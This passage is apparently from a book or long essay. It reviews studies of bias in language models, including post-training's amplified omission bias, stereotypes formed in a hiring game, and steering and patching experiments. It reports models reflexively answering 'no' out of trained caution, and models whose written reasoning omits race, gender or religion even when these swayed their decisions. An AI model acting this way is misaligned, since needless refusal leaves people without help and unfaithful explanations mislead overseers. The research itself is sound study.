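A study of moral advice points to the later stage of training. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 Americans and several models. Compared with the people, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. Follow-up studies, including one that used everyday problems from Reddit, found the same.

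The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the wording shifted answers by 4.6 percentage points in people and by 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The models chose to help others about half the time when doing so required a change of course, compared with 99.25% of the time when it required only carrying on as before.

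*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version with pretraining alone did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

The pretrained model in the earlier study might have seemed unbiased because it answered badly. Centaur had been trained extensively to answer experimental questions and still didn't show the chatbot's biases, so the chatbot training is the more likely cause. Cheung and colleagues cautiously reach the same conclusion. Their comparison covers only one model family and can't show which part of Meta's post-training was responsible.

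One plausible cause of the bias is that raters and developers reward caution. An assistant that declines a risky request usually causes less trouble than one that agrees, and a model could extend that caution to a question about a roommate. The bias would then still come from human data, but it would reflect people's preference for a cautious assistant rather than their own omission bias, and they might never give a friend the same advice.

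This result doesn't contradict the swapping experiment, which included no training on human ratings and didn't test omission bias in moral dilemmas. Different biases may arise at different stages of training.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training consistently made models match people less well on Psych-201, a large dataset of human behaviour. This held across model families and sizes, and the gap widened in newer generations. The result can still fit with findings that tuning strengthens human biases, because a model can be unlike people by having too much of a human bias, as with omission bias. The result applies to assistant training, not to all further training. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* notes that Centaur matched people much better, even on tasks outside its training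 data.

### Preferences that run against human prejudice

Models sometimes favour the groups that people have disfavoured, which we would not expect if they simply absorbed human prejudice. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex. All nine had significant biases, and the open-source models more strongly preferred marginalised groups.

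The evidence on bias is less clear for selection decisions, such as hiring, than for choices in dilemmas. American employers favoured White names in the field experiment with résumés. GPT-4 approved Black and White people at almost the same rate in Bai and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions, but the same team's hiring task with accents showed the traditional bias.

Post-training is an obvious possible cause of the reversals. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, it seemed to improve what a model wrote about African Americans only when the prompt named them. If post-training trains a model to respond more favourably whenever it detects a disadvantaged group, the model could favour an applicant whose race is stated and rate lower one whose race is only implied.

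A reversed preference is still a bias, because the judgement changes with group membership. It may still come from people, since human writing contains arguments for equality as well as prejudice, and raters may reward answers that make up for past discrimination. But it rules out the simplest explanation, that a model's bias is an average of how people have treated each group.

### Biases that models form by trial and error

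Some biases don't come from anything written about a group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game with four invented groups: Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job and one applicant from each group, chose one, and earned a point if the hire succeeded. It was told the result after each choice. The jobs fell into four types, represented by lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

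The mechanism needs only a sensible player. Suppose the player estimates a group's chance of success in one type of job as:

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{hires} + 2}$$

The player's estimate of an untried group's success rate starts at 1/2. If the player happens to hire a Tufa doctor and she succeeds, the estimate for Tufas rises to 2/3, so the player chooses a Tufa for the next medical job too. Because 90% of hires succeed, there is only a one-in-nine chance that failures will ever equal successes, and the player may never learn that an Aima would have done just as well. Likewise, if the first successful janitor is a Weki, the player keeps hiring Wekis as janitors.

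This costs the player nothing, since the other groups would have earned the same number of points. The applicants bear the cost.

The researchers measured the result with a stratification index, which uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \operatorname{mean}_{g} H(p_g), \quad H(p) = -\sum_{j} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here *p* is the distribution of a group's hires across the four job types. A group spread evenly over all four has an entropy of 2 and adds no stratification. A group split evenly between two types has an entropy of 1, and a group confined to one type has an entropy of 0, so the index runs from 0 to 2. Fair random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even.

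People scored 0.84. In the paper's original version, which Wu and colleagues revised in July 2026, the leading models averaged 1.39, with the reasoning model o3 at 1.83 and Qwen 2.5 72B closest to people at 0.89. Within each model family, newer and larger models stratified more. Better learning from feedback made this bias worse, because a model that picks almost at random can't form a stereotype. Similarly, better logic went with more belief bias.

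The invented names make it unlikely that the models had learned these associations in training, but a name might still sound like a doctor's. The researchers therefore checked whether the same groups got the same jobs in each run, using a score on which 0 means identical patterns every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the pattern changed a good deal between runs. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning was an exception, with one of the highest stratification scores (1.79) but only 0.30 on this check. The prompt always listed the groups in the same order, so a fixed tendency to favor certain names or positions in the list may explain part of its result.

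People can form stereotypes in the same way. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) showed that false beliefs about equal groups can arise from too little exploration. The hiring game comes from a later study, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, in which human participants played the game and then rated the groups differently in character and ability. The tests of the models measured who got which job, so they don't establish that the models formed opinions of the groups, as people did.

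The bias also weakened when exploration was more worthwhile. When only 10% of hires succeeded, early choices usually failed and the models tried other groups more often. When the researchers added a bonus that shrank each time a model hired from the same group for the same type of job, most models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would. Asking the models to be fair helped less, and making their answers more random made little difference for most models.

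These biases fail the fourth test because their content comes from feedback within one conversation. The models couldn't have learned from human text that Tufas make good doctors. Yechiam and Tarabeih found an intermediate case, in which models derived a preference between two currencies from human choices that didn't imply one. In both cases the models drew a conclusion they couldn't have copied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only repeat associations from their training data.

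Human data may still contribute indirectly. To generalise from doctors to vets but not to janitors, a model needs information about which jobs are alike, and it presumably got that from text. Its tendency to stick with early successes may also come from human data, from post-training that rewards success, or from neither. Running the hiring game on a pretrained model and its chatbot version, as Cheung and colleagues did with moral dilemmas, would help to separate these explanations.

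## What happens inside a model when it gives a biased answer?

The fifth test looks for an internal state that causes a model's biased answers. Researchers can search a model far more thoroughly than they can search a person's brain, because they can record every number the model calculates and change any of them. Doing so requires access to the model's weights, so most of these experiments use open models, which are usually smaller than the leading commercial ones.

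### Reading a state and changing it

As a model processes text, each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Probing means training a simple program to read some fact from these numbers. If a probe can tell whether a prompt mentioned lives saved or lives lost, the activations contain that information. The model may not use it, though, just as it may not use the associations in word embeddings.

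To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. One method, patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. If activations from the "lives lost" prompt make the model gamble when the prompt says "lives saved", they carry the effect of the wording. Another method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations. A common way to get that list, described in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract:

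$$v = \mu_A - \mu_B$$

Real lists of activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If the average is (2, 5, 1) for prompts about women and (2, 1, 1) for prompts about men, the difference is (0, 4, 0). Researchers call this difference a direction. Adding it to the activations for a prompt about a man moves them closer to those for a prompt about a woman. Researchers often compare the effect with that of adding a random direction of the same size, because any large change to the activations might change the answer.

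Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, could read a state inside a model, but it didn't seem to control the model's behavior. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, a direction built from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished open outcomes from settled ones, even in new prompts. Steering along it hardly affected the model's bets. On a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered, and the median change was zero.

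That doesn't prove that the model ignores the distinction. When Walsh and Barkett asked it directly whether an outcome was settled, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, so the direction they steered along may have been a poor way to change the state. A state can also matter in one task and not in another. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), three models carried a signal of their own opinion under every wording of a request. Steering against that signal changed their answers to hypothetical questions, but not their answers when the prompt told them to argue for one side.

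### When a true conclusion passes for a valid one

The most detailed evidence about a human-like error concerns belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is plausible. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three kinds of logical problem. Both did better when the content supported the logic, and the advantage was small on the easiest problems and larger on harder ones. Some later models show almost none of this bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B was 46.9 percentage points more accurate when logic and intuition agreed than when they conflicted, but the gap was under one point for Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20B.

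In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the cause in ten open models, using 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though it is false. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly without reasoning first.

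| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

The model did 39 points worse on valid arguments when the conclusion was false, and about 31 points worse on invalid arguments when the conclusion was true. The bias score of 0.35 is the average of these two drops, written as a proportion. When the model reasoned step by step, the score fell to 0.10.

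Bertolazzi and colleagues then built one direction from arguments that the model judged valid or invalid, and another from single statements that it judged true or false. The two were similar, with cosines of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The validity direction had little similarity to directions for whether a request was harmless or whether one word named a broader category than another. Steering with the truth direction in some later layers flipped judgements of validity, and steering with the validity direction flipped judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, the bias tended to be stronger when the two directions were more similar.

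The model may be confusing validity with truth. Alternatively, since "valid" and "true" both express approval, the directions might share a general tendency towards approval, which would also flip both kinds of judgement. The comparison with harmlessness only partly rules this out. The overlap between the directions can't fully explain the bias, because it was about as large when the models reasoned before answering, even though the bias had mostly gone.

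In another intervention, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the truth task from those for the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias score fell from 0.35 to 0.07 with almost no change in overall accuracy. Reducing the bias without disrupting the rest of the task is better evidence that the internal state helps produce biased answers in ordinary use than flipping answers is, since flipping them shows only that later layers respond to a state when someone puts it there.

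Finding a causal direction can establish more than any test of behaviour can, but it can't establish that the bias works as it does in a human mind. In the most influential account of belief bias in people, a fast, intuitive process responds to the conclusion and a slower one has to check the logic. Two similar directions in a network aren't evidence enough that it has two such processes, and nobody in these studies made a comparable change in a person's brain. The origin of the bias is also uncertain. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that it arises because models see few valid arguments with false premises in training, but they haven't tested this.

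Steering can also change something other than what the researchers intended. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 arguments to build a direction from biased answers to correct ones. Steering with it cut the smallest Llama model's bias from 44 points to 6 and raised its accuracy from 58% to 74%. But this model and one other did best when steered the opposite way, which is odd if the direction leads towards correct reasoning. Reversing the direction mainly shifted accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so it may partly control how readily a model answers "valid".

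For two models, no fixed amount of steering helped when the prompt gave no examples. Valentino and colleagues therefore predicted whether an argument was valid from the majority label among the most similar stored examples, much as the twelve-record program predicts a person's computer skills. They then steered according to the prediction. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points in models that fixed steering had not helped. The activations evidently contained information about validity that the models' answers didn't fully reflect.

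### Pathways for anchors and groups

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* by tracing the influence of an irrelevant number through four Qwen and Llama models. They used 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. A sentence about a slot machine came before each question and contained a low number, a high number or a row of X's. All four models, including the two that had only been pretrained, shifted their answers towards the number they had seen.

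The researchers estimated how much each connection between parts of the network contributed to this shift. To check the resulting ranking, they kept the top connections as they were in the run with X's, replaced everything else with activations from the run with a number, and measured how much of the shift disappeared. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high numbers, and the connections found for one worked nearly as well for the other. The same mechanism therefore seems to pull the model's estimates both up and down.

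Post-training changed which connections mattered. In the pretrained Qwen model, keeping its own top 5% of connections removed 92% of the effect of a low number, but keeping the top 5% from the post-trained version removed only 29%. A company that finds and corrects an anchoring pathway may have to look for it again after further training. The results apply to multiple-choice answers, though, and a model that writes out an estimate might use other pathways.

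Social bias can be harder to isolate. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied why four older models tend to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". In Llama 3 8B, patching the 1% of connections most involved in the bias reduced it by 36%, compared with 10% for random connections. But patching also damaged the model's general command of language, which may account for some of the reduction. Prama and colleagues state that they are not claiming the models have group identities or think about groups as people do.

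### A frame that works differently from the inside

The clearest warning against assuming that a state related to a prompt explains the prompt's effect comes from framing research. *Framing Matters* (2026) found signs of changed decisions mainly in models' later layers, but it only read the models' activity and did not intervene on it. Margolin's working paper *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) did intervene. Gemma 3 12B played a silver trader whom another bank repeatedly asked to help manipulate the price. It complied with 5% of neutrally worded requests, 25% of those that stressed what both banks could lose and 33% of those that also made the model responsible for the loss.

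Margolin then recorded the activations that texts about loss and blame produced in the model, and injected them throughout new simulations. The model refused all 60 requests, although the injections should have increased collusion if these states caused the framing effect. At one saved decision, however, injected states made the model sell as asked in 37 of 40 replies, compared with none of ten for a random state of the same strength. The states therefore affected decisions, but their influence depended on the rest of the conversation and didn't reproduce the framing effect.

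### Reading "black" as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why models that reject racial stereotypes when asked still follow them in word association tests. They wrote 9,232 prompts. Some asked a model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", and others asked how far it agreed with such a pairing. They compared two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining.

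| Share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | Pretrained only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matching words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger, given that random matching would give 50% in the second row. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the post-trained model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues suspected that the model was reading "black" and "white" as colours, which would keep its training against racism from taking effect.

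To check, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from the matching task in the smaller Llama 3 8B and patched them into a question that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. Their score is the average change in the probability of "color" minus the change for "race", so a positive score means the activations shifted the answer towards colour. The score was 0.19 in the post-trained model and close to zero, at about -0.02, in the pretrained one. For names, the post-trained model's score was -0.35, so it could represent race when the context made it clear.

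Next came two interventions on the post-trained 8B model. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut the stereotyped matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. This worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18, which makes it less likely that any disturbance would have had the same effect. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial cut the figure to 42.4%. (The 54.9% reduction that Sun and colleagues credit to injected activations in their introduction is this fine-tuning result, in percentage points.)

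The injection is good evidence that how the model interprets the words affects its answers. The fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the examples also described racial inequality, and the model afterwards began answers with phrases such as "Considering Black and White racial perspectives". It may have learned to discuss discrimination as well as to recognise race. The 8B model is also an imperfect substitute for the larger one, because it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions and so lacked the contrast between direct and indirect answers that the theory was meant to explain.

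As with Bai and colleagues' word test, the answers may also partly reflect the connotations of colour words. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging harm, but a model could link a colour with bad things without having a belief about a group.

Sun and colleagues compare the model's apparent failure to represent race with race blindness in people, who sometimes avoid mentioning race to seem fair and can leave subtle biases unchallenged as a result. The outcomes are alike, but a person who avoids the subject has usually noticed it. The researchers also warn against treating the two as the same, since people may have psychological and strategic motives for not seeing race.

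### Removing race from a hiring decision

The opposite intervention can also reduce bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. When told not to discriminate, the models were nearly unbiased in a simple test. Adding realistic details about the employer, or telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

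In four open models, they found directions for race and gender and moved every résumé to a neutral point on each. For a single direction, the calculation is:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. If White applicants average 2 and Black applicants average 4, the midpoint is 3, and a résumé at 4.5 moves to 3 with everything else unchanged. This adjustment reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below one. It also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

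The method also worked when the résumés omitted names and revealed race only through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse or the mostly White Emory. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so they contained nothing specific to those colleges. This result is relevant to the earlier puzzle about an applicant whose sex is revealed only by a detail. The models seem to have inferred race from the college and then used race to make the decision. If they had simply associated Morehouse with better candidates, neutralising a general direction for race should have made little difference.

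Adding race reduced bias in one study and removing it reduced bias in the other, but these results don't conflict, because the biases ran in opposite directions. In the matching task, a stronger representation of race made the model less likely to link "black" with bad things, and in hiring, it made the models more likely to choose Black candidates. Both results fit a tendency to respond more favourably to Black people when the model represents race, though the studies used different models.

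### Reasons that the written reasoning omits

A model's written explanation can leave out a bias that affected its answer, so reading it may not be a substitute for searching the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations of several commercial models that had shown significant bias and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. This was true even of the 63 résumés they examined most closely, on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender.

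In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. One language model proposed factors that might sway decisions on job, loan or university applications, and wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. Seven other models then decided on the applications and gave their reasoning. A factor counted as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

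The unmentioned biases shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gender biases favoured women and the racial biases favoured minorities, as in Karvonen and Marks's study. Others were less expected, such as QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers when the job didn't call for Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts too high in one and acceptable in the other.

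Any single changed decision could be noise, so the bias shows only in the imbalance over many pairs. In some of those pairs, the reasoning may omit religion because religion made no difference. The method also relies on language models to write variations that change only the factor being tested, and to recognise when the reasoning mentions that factor. The model used to check for mentions agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

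A model can mention a factor and still be unfair. For one race-related factor, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok noted demographic details and called them irrelevant, which the method counts as a mention even if those details influenced the result.

We would also expect Ms O, who rejects Mary without knowing why, to omit her reason. But models could also omit race because post-training discourages them from citing it, whatever their activations represent. Researchers could help separate these explanations by probing a model's activations for race while it writes its reasoning, and neutralising that representation partway through. Karvonen and Marks intervened on the internals of open models but checked written reasoning mostly in commercial ones, so they didn't connect the two.
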